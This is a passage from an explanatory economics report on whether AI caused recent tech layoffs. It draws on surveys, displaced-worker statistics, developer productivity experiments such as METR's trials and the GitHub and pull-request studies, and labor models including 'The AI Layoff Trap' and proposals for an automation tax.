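The survey's designers tried not to lead companies toward an AI explanation. They asked about hiring and layoffs first, then offered AI as one of several reasons, and only afterward asked about AI directly. About 7% of companies said AI tools had contributed to broad layoffs or the closing of teams, up from 5% six months earlier. Four times as many, 28%, named efficiency measures, which could include AI. About 10% said they had hired fewer people because of AI, up from 3%. (A line in the publication's summary has these companies hiring more people because of AI, but the detailed results show the opposite.)

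Half of the companies planning layoffs said AI had influenced their plans, up from 29%. Plans can also understate what companies later do. In December 2025, about 5% of companies planned to reduce hiring because of AI, and about twice as many later said they had done so, although the wording of the question had changed.

These answers have some of the same weaknesses as the executives'. Israel's industry also faces its own pressures, such as exchange-rate changes that raise the cost of local staff, so its layoff rates can't stand in for America's.

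### How many laid-off workers found jobs

Every two years, the US government asks people who lost jobs what happened next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) gives the January 2026 results for people who lost jobs from 2023 to 2025. The bureau counts workers as "displaced" if their workplace closed or moved, there wasn't enough work, or their employer abolished their position, whether or not AI was involved.

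The main results cover people who had held the lost job for at least three years. The bureau also publishes totals for everyone who lost a job, so readers can estimate how those with less time in the job did.

| Lost job | People | Working in January 2026 | Unemployed | Not in the labor force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries, three years or more | 3,324,000 | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| Information, three years or more | 108,000 | 77% | 8% | 15% |
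| Information, less than three years | about 97,000 | about 55% | about 31% | about 14% |
| Professional and technical services, three years or more | 389,000 | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Experienced workers from the information sector did better than most people who lost jobs. Those with less time in the job did much worse. This fits the payroll evidence that young office workers have had the most trouble, though people who are new to a job aren't always early in their careers. The result for professional and technical services is also worrying, but that group includes law firms, accountants and consultants as well as computer systems design, and the bureau doesn't separate them.

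The samples are very small. The survey reaches about 60,000 of more than 130 million US households, so the estimate of 108,000 information workers is probably based on 50 respondents or fewer. With 50 respondents, the 77% figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The survey also can't include people who left the country after losing their jobs, which matters in tech because the industry employs many people on temporary visas.

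Interviewers asked how long people had gone without work, but the bureau's release doesn't include figures for the answers. The share working in January 2026 can't be used to work out a typical search time, because some people had had three years to find a job by then and others only a few weeks. The bureau notes that people who found work weren't necessarily in their old industries, but it doesn't list the new ones.

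The release compares pay for people who lost full-time jobs and found new ones. Across all industries, 49% of those who reported their earnings made at least as much as before, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier. The bureau's estimates imply that about 60% of former information workers who reported their earnings made at least as much as before. Nearly half of these workers made at least 20% more.

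That doesn't look like a collapse in the value of tech workers' skills, but the result is based on perhaps 20 people and excludes everyone still looking for work. The release also doesn't show how much people had earned before, so pay in the new job is weak evidence about high earners as a group. An engineer who went from $300,000 to $240,000 and an office assistant who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would fall into the same category.

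## Experiments and workplace studies: how much programming AI takes over

Surveys record what executives believe AI has done to their staffing. Experiments and workplace data can help show whether AI could have done the work of the people laid off, and since when. Most of this research is about programming, so it doesn't cover the recruiters, salespeople and office managers who are also in the layoff counts.

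AI went from suggesting lines of code in 2022 to writing most of the code at some companies by early 2026. That makes it a plausible cause of some recent layoffs, but not of most earlier ones.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one, because they could have otherwise saved AI for the easy tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save them time.

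That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Either difference could be due to chance, since the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

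METR believes the true gain was larger, because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

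The refusals are evidence that programmers had come to rely on AI, but not of how much time it saved. The first trial showed that people can misjudge the time saved. AI users surveyed by METR (2026) gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They also estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people and measured different things, but the contrast is a reason to discount the larger estimates.

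### From one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks

METR also tests AI models on their own. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

The longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached as much as 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper also reports that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

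A 27-hour time horizon doesn't mean a model can do 27 hours of an engineer's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than an employee who knows the code. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Most jobs involve working with other people and have goals that are harder to define.

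A model that succeeds half the time also leaves people a lot of work to check. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who doesn't know in advance which tasks the model will fail still needs someone who can recognize the failures.

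AI is weaker at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Many senior engineers' jobs include deciding what is worth building, and these results suggest that AI is much further from taking over that work than from taking over the coding.

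### A company that ordered twice the output

Test tasks can't show what happens when a whole company adopts AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can check before the company adopts them).

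The company reached the target after ten months. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. By April 2026, the company was labeling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. About 12% came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but they probably understate an effect that grows over time. The developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

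The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't account for bugs that nobody had noticed yet.

The gains were similar for junior and senior engineers. They were 44% in newer code but only 12% in code collections started before 2022, and the 12% could be chance. If that holds elsewhere, older companies such as Oracle may gain less than young ones. The company studied did not limit AI use and pushed strongly for its adoption, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on the industry average. Some executives claim far larger gains. Dave Clark, founder of the logistics startup Auger, told Herrera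 that about 80 engineers there now work at the speed of 800.

AI was cheap compared with a programmer's pay. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, a rate of about $10,000 a year.

The extra code put a strain on the people who check it. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. AI was taking over some of the checking as well as the writing, as Cloudflare says it has done. Human reviewers often approved code without commenting, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

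### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each stage from writing code to releasing a finished product, not just pull requests. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, before most people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that a developer supervises; and agents that work alone.

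| What they counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by 30%. Only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study has no release estimate for these agents because they can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than releases.

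Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Many of the additional apps had hardly any users.

This is good evidence that code is a poor measure of useful output, but the finding may not apply to large employers. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses. Many companies also update their products continuously, without publishing each update as a release on GitHub.

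### Where the rest of the time goes

Before a feature reaches users, somebody has to decide what to build, agree on a design with other teams, test and review the code, and fix what breaks. Faster coding leaves most of that work to be done.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them for coding, and AI makes the coding three times as fast:

60 + (40 ÷ 3) = 73.3 hours

Total time falls by about 27%. If coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours. If the 27% saving is offset by 10 more hours of checking AI's code, the total is 83.3 hours and the saving is only 17%. Extra checking is common. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* describes another study, in which review times rose by 49% and canceled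 out the time saved on writing.

Demirer and colleagues have a more general version of this argument. They estimate how easily extra code can substitute for human effort at the next stage, on a scale where 0 means not at all and anything above 1 means fairly easily. Their estimate is 0.25. In their model, if the supply of code grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

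[*θA*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the estimate of 0.25, and *θ* measures how much that stage depends on the supply of code. If *θ* is set to 0.5 for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This limit applies as long as people have to do the later work. Output could rise further if AI became good at reviewing and testing, or if a company moved programmers into those jobs.

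### How much AI does without a person

On 23 July 2026, the day after Chakrabarti's article, Google researchers published ATLAS, a study of how people use the company's AI. *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes it as the largest of its kind. The researchers used software to classify 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження Google* (2026). People mostly used AI as a collaborator, for research, drafts and troubleshooting. The average worker used it for 21% of their tasks, and fewer than 10% of interactions seemed intended to automate non-routine mental work.

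Workers in better-paid occupations used AI more. That is consistent with Chakrabarti's claim about high earners, but it doesn't show that they lost jobs to AI.

The study probably understates automation at companies, because it left out Google's business products, which the company doesn't log. Google also has a commercial interest in showing that AI helps workers. Anthropic's research on its own users found more automation. 财联社's *谷歌研究：AI目前更多是在辅助员工 而非取代员工* (2026) adds that the study doesn't show whether people finished their tasks or saved time.

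AI companies use their own tools heavily, so their programmers should be among the first whose work AI takes over. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code. But about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The share of code that AI writes can be much higher than the share of programming it does unaided.

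DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check that estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A laboratory can also progress faster without employing fewer programmers.

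### What AI could do when the layoffs happened

The table lists the tracker's yearly totals alongside the tools available at the time. METR's measurements for 2025 and 2026 come from the sources above and from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The earlier time horizons are rough estimates based on an assumed doubling every seven months, reaching one hour in March 2025.

| Period | Tech layoffs | Main AI tools for programmers | Time horizon |
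|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 429,589 | Autocomplete (from June 2022), then chatbots | About 1 to 14 minutes |
| 2024 | 152,922 | Autocomplete and chatbots | About 15 to 45 minutes |
| 2025 | 122,606 | Supervised agents, then agents working alone (from May) | About 1 hour in March, 5 hours by the end of the year |
| 2026, to 22 July | 123,505 | Both kinds of agent | About 12 hours in February |

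Most of these layoffs happened before coding agents came into wide use in early 2025. In January 2023, the worst month for layoffs, the time horizon was probably about five minutes.

Early AI tools helped programmers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomized trials of autocomplete, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, give or take about 20 percentage points. In principle, a company with a gain that size could do the same coding with a fifth fewer programmers. But GitHub Copilot, the first widely used autocomplete tool, came out in June 2022, after the layoffs had begun.

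AI is a much more plausible cause of the layoffs of 2025 and 2026, particularly the later ones. Amazon's first round of cuts came in October 2025, when GPT-5, with a time horizon of just over two hours, was still recent. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output per developer eventually doubled, but by July 2025 it had risen only about a quarter. AI's share of the code rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. If Amazon's engineers were on a similar path, its October cuts came before most of the gains.

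Block laid off staff in February 2026, the same month Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a time horizon of about 12 hours. The true figure could be from 5 to 66 hours, because there were few tasks that long to test it on. Cloudflare and Meta cut staff in May. By then AI could do a good deal of the programming at all three companies. However, Meta's cancellation of a second wave of layoffs shows that strong performance on test tasks doesn't guarantee that agents can replace staff.

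### Faster programmers and fewer programmers

None of these studies measures whether employers then cut staff. METR timed individual tasks, Demirer and colleagues followed GitHub accounts rather than payrolls, and Google's researchers classified conversations.

At the company with the doubling target, though, total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while pull requests per active developer grew to 2.09 times. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.48, so about 48% more people were submitting code than before. This isn't a headcount, because some of them may have been managers who had previously written little code. But the company doesn't appear to have used AI to get by with fewer programmers.

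Demirer told Eastwood that companies should start by making teams smaller. They could then retrain people for the later stages of a project, hire others for that work, or keep all their developers and run more teams. The same increase in coding speed could therefore lead to layoffs at one company and new projects at another, depending partly on how much more software customers want.

To find out which is more common, researchers would need to link AI use at many companies to the number of programmers each one employs. Ramp's study of its customers comes closest, but its results cover total staff and entry-level hiring, not programmers in particular.

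## Economic models: when cheaper software work means fewer jobs

Whether faster programming leads to fewer jobs depends largely on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

### Jobs and revenue in the simplest model

Suppose wages are a company's only cost. Each worker earns *w* and produces *A* units of software, and competition keeps the price equal to the labor cost of a unit. If *e* is the same at every price and *B* stands for the size of the market, then

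price = *w* ÷ *A*

units sold = *B* × (*w* ÷ *A*)^(−*e*)

jobs = units sold ÷ *A* = *B* × *w*^(−*e*) × *A*^(*e* − 1)

If *w* and *B* stay the same, employment is proportional to *A*^(*e* − 1). Higher productivity lowers the price, so customers buy more units, but each unit takes less work. Revenue (price times units sold) equals the wage bill here, so it changes by the same factor as employment.

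| If productivity doubles and the price halves | Units sold | Jobs | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5 | 141% of before | 71% | 71% |
| *e* = 1 | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| *e* = 1.5 | 283% | 141% | 141% |

So this model can't produce the combination of job losses and growing revenue that Chakrabarti describes. A growing market doesn't change this, because a larger *B* raises jobs and revenue equally.

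Revenue can rise while jobs fall if the company has costs other than wages. Suppose wages make up half the cost of a unit, and servers, chips and marketing make up the rest. Doubling productivity then cuts the price by 25% instead of 50%. If *e* is 1.5, the company sells 54% more units and its revenue rises by 15%, but it needs 23% fewer workers. Jobs would grow only if *e* were above about 2.4.

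A company might also keep its price the same and take the saving as profit. It would then sell as much as before with half the workers. If its market grew by 10% for other reasons, revenue would rise by 10% while employment fell by 45%.

Theory therefore has no trouble reconciling displacement with rising revenue, although a correction of overhiring can produce the same combination.

### How much more software people want

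The elasticity of demand can change as a market matures. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, used two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries to explain why automation first added jobs there and later removed them. Demand was highly elastic at first, so falling prices raised sales enough to increase employment. Later, customers had most of what they wanted, so further price cuts added few sales. Bessen expects today's technologies to shrink some industries and expand others, and workers to find it difficult to move between them.

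It is unclear which stage software has reached. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that cheaper production could make it worthwhile to build applications that nobody would have paid for at the old cost. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. The paper treats the size of the effect as an open empirical question. Demirer and colleagues found that AI led to more new apps but did not increase total app use, which suggests that demand for consumer apps isn't very elastic. Businesses' demand for custom software could be quite different.

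The formula also assumes that selling more software always takes more people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains why that depends on how easily technology can substitute for workers. In its example, output depends on a human and a technological component, and AI makes the technological one twice as efficient. Output rises by about 48% if the two substitute easily for each other, but by only 33% if they substitute poorly, because the human component limits it. Elastic demand creates jobs only while people remain hard to replace. If an AI agent could do a developer's whole job, a company with more orders could run more agents instead of hiring.

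*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and dismiss a person if an AI can do the job and the wage savings cover the cost of firing. In the model, AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when demand is inelastic, but by almost nothing when demand is highly elastic.

In that model, when AI is much cheaper than people, layoffs account for about 59% of the lost jobs and reduced hiring accounts for the rest. When AI costs nearly as much as a person, layoffs stop and reduced hiring accounts for all the lost jobs. The second pattern resembles the shortfall among young workers in the payroll records, though high interest rates can also reduce hiring without adding layoffs.

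### New tasks for people

All these models start from a fixed list of jobs, but technology also creates work. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish two effects: automation lowers the demand for labor by moving existing tasks from people to machines, while new tasks in which people have an advantage raise it again.

Suppose people at a software company do 100 equally large tasks. AI takes over 30 of them, and the company adds 20 new ones for people, such as checking AI-written code and deciding what AI agents may do. People now do 90 tasks. If the company had added 40, they would be doing 110, even though AI had still taken over 30.

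But new tasks may not go to the people who lost the old ones. A recruiter Meta laid off can't necessarily take one of the AI engineering jobs now open. New work can also take years to appear, and AI may learn to do it soon afterward. The theory explains why counting only automated tasks overstates job losses, but it can't predict whether enough new tasks will appear this time.

### The AI Layoff Trap

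*The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, argues that companies might automate more than is good even for their own profits. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages. The worker then has less to spend, but most of the lost sales would have gone to the firm's competitors.

In the model, identical firms sell to the same market, and each decides what share of its tasks to automate. The right-hand column has invented values for a worked example.

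| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | A worker's pay for one task | 1 |
| *c* | The cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| *s* = *w* − *c* | The firm's saving | 0.7 |
| *λ* | The share of income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| *η* | The share of lost pay that laid-off workers recover, from new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* | The spending the industry loses per automated task | 0.35 |
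| *k* | How steeply the difficulty of fitting AI into the firm rises | 1 |
| *N* | The number of firms | 10 |

Let *α* be the share of its tasks that one firm automates, and *ā* the average share across all *N* firms. Automation changes the firm's profit, per task it performs, by

*sα* − *ℓā* − *kα*²/2

The first term is the saving, and the second is the firm's share of the industry's lost sales. The last term is the cost of fitting AI into the business, which grows faster than *α* because firms automate the easy tasks first.

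When one firm raises *α*, the average *ā* rises by only 1/*N* as much. The firm therefore counts only *ℓ*/*N* of the spending it destroys, and it stops automating when a little more would add nothing to its profit:

*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0, so *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

If the firms decided together, *α* and *ā* would be the same number, and they would count the whole loss:

*s* − *ℓ* − *kα* = 0, so *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

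Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the amount of excess automation:

gap = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

In the example, each firm automates 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5% of its tasks, but 0.7 − 0.35 = 35% would be best for all of them. Automation raises profit by only about 0.012 per task at 66.5%, compared with 0.061 at 35%. Workers also do worse at the higher rate, losing 47% of their income instead of 25%.

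Firms may be unable to stop even if they all know this. The table shows how much one firm gains or loses per task, depending on its own choice and the choice its nine competitors make.

| One firm's choice | Competitors automate 35% | Competitors automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Automate 35% | +0.061 | −0.038 |
| Automate 66.5% | +0.111 | +0.012 |

The firm earns more by automating 66.5% whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Ganz (2026) points out in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* that Karl Marx described much the same problem, in which competition forces each business into choices that harm them all.

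### Does the trap fit the tech industry?

The example assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, which is far too high for tech. A laid-off engineer may cancel a few subscriptions and put off buying a phone, but most of an engineer's pay goes to housing, food, taxes and savings. In addition, businesses buy many of the industry's products.

If *λ* is 0.02 and everything else stays the same, *ℓ* falls to 0.014. Firms then automate 69.9% of tasks when 68.6% would be best, so the trap adds only about 1.3 percentage points. They still automate most of the work, but almost entirely because AI is cheaper.

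A defender of the model could say that one industry is too small a unit to study. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all the others, so a single-sector model understates the harm. If companies everywhere were replacing workers, *λ* would be the share of income that people spend on anything. With *λ* at 1 and a very large number of firms, the same example gives 70% automation when none would be best.

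However, the tech layoffs are much too few to have started a spiral like that. Even if all 399,033 people laid off from January 2024 to 22 July 2026 had been American, and none had found work since, their losses would equal about 0.25% of US jobs.

The model also does not easily explain layoffs at companies with growing revenue. In its basic version, total revenue falls as firms automate, because workers have less to spend and nothing else changes. Block, whose layoffs Falk and Tsoukalas cite, had rising revenue and gross profit. Growth in sales to other customers could hide a small loss of this kind, but then the sales figures would not be evidence for the trap.

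As a test, Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology should normally raise profits. Meta's profit fell in the quarter of its May layoffs, but because of higher costs, not lost customers. Falk and Tsoukalas expect the effect to be strongest in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support and software services, rather than among the dominant tech companies. They also say that displacement is still too small for their test to work. Their paper models what could happen and doesn't measure any layoffs.

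### Changing the assumptions

The trap persists when Falk and Tsoukalas relax some of their assumptions. Falling wages make automation less attractive, so it takes more competitors for the trap to appear, but each firm still ignores most of the harm it does to the others. Letting new firms enter the market doesn't remove the trap either, and having more competitors widens the gap.

Better AI makes the gap larger too. A firm whose AI produces more than a person could hopes to take customers from its competitors, but when they all do the same, none gains any. (This doesn't mean better AI leaves people worse off overall, because lower prices let them buy more with each dollar.)

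Spending by the firms' owners shrinks the gap, since some of the saved wages return to the industry as sales. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a local economy with a similar feedback and finds that owners' spending changes the strength of that feedback. Quick re-employment can remove the feedback, but only if the new jobs are local, because people who move away spend their money elsewhere.

That makes *η*, the share of lost pay that workers recover, one of the most important numbers in the model. Raising *η* from 0.3 to 0.8 shrinks the gap in the example from 31.5 points to 9. At 1 the gap disappears, and above 1, when displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations and industries, as they did in earlier waves of technological change. Falk and Tsoukalas reply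 that displaced workers have historically suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, which would put *η* below 1. The two claims are compatible, because workers who find new jobs may earn less than they did before.

### The case for an automation tax

Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies. A tax on profits doesn't change how much firms automate, because the choice that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, adds the same amount to spending however much firms automate. Giving workers a share of profits helps a little, but even giving them all the profits would shrink the gap in the example only to 28.6 points. An agreement among nine of the ten firms would reduce their excess automation to 3.5 points, but each would earn more by breaking it.

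Their preferred policy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm it does to competitors:

tax = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)

In the example, the tax is 0.315, or 31.5% of a worker's pay for the task. It cuts the firm's saving from 0.7 to 0.385, and the firm then automates 35% of its tasks, the jointly best rate. The government could spend the revenue on retraining or on insurance against lost wages, which would raise *η* and allow a lower tax later.

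For tech, with *λ* at 0.02, the same formula gives a tax of only 1.26% of pay, or about $1,900 a year for a job that pays $150,000. That would hardly affect a decision to replace someone with much cheaper software. A higher tax would need a different justification, such as harm to the wider economy or a wish to protect workers even at some cost to profits.

The government would also have to measure how much each company automates. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and audits. But if AI helps ten engineers do the work of twelve, it is hard to say which tasks it has automated. Companies could also avoid the tax by moving work abroad, which Falk and Tsoukalas consider a reason for countries to act together.

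### What critics dispute

In the newsletter Forward Future, Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, accepts that the trap exists but rejects the paper's conclusion about that policy. He argues that Falk and Tsoukalas defined basic income as a fixed sum that couldn't affect automation, then found that it had no effect. He says a guaranteed income could help people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, all of which would raise *η*.

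This is a fair objection to the paper's summary, which lists basic income among the policies that fail, though the paper warns against applying the result to every design. But Santens doesn't show that *η* would rise by much. His evidence is a study of Alaska's yearly payment to residents, which found no effect on overall employment. That suggests people wouldn't stop working, but it doesn't show how much pay laid-off workers would recover.

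Santens also objects to taxing automation as if it were pollution. He thinks the harm comes from tying people's income to their jobs, so he would tax the gains from AI and share them out without trying to slow automation. The disagreement is partly about aims. Falk and Tsoukalas ask what rate of automation is best for firms and workers as things stand, while Santens wants to change how people get their income.

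Falk and Tsoukalas cite a scenario by the firm Citrini Research in which layoffs reduce spending, which leads to more layoffs, without limit. The economist Brian Albrecht disputes this scenario in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. He argues that when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more, which slows the cycle.

This objection applies to *The AI Layoff Trap* because its model in effect sets the elasticity *e* to 1. Lower prices let customers buy more, but they don't change the total customers spend on the industry. If *e* were 1.5, cheaper software would attract money that people now spend on other things, which could offset some or all of the spending lost through layoffs. If *e* were 0.5, falling prices would reduce the industry's revenue further. Other industries would gain or lose the difference, so this objection is stronger for a single sector than for the whole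 economy.

Other writers oppose automation taxes in general, without addressing this model. The Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, considers it misguided to design taxes now for a disruption that may not come. Michel (2026) argues in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* that taxing AI would hurt the workers it is meant to help. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, he adds that very high taxes would push AI development abroad and leave fewer Americans building and using the new tools.

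Another argument for changing taxes doesn't depend on lost customers. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera that the United States taxes labor at an effective rate of 25.5% and software and equipment at 5%. If those rates simply add to what an employer pays, a worker paid $100 costs $125.50, while software that does the same work for $115 before tax costs $120.75, so the company saves money by choosing the less efficient option. Michel disputes the estimate, citing criticisms of its methods. But if it is roughly right, the tax system encourages some automation that wouldn't otherwise save money, and lowering taxes on labor would reduce that incentive without anyone counting automated tasks.
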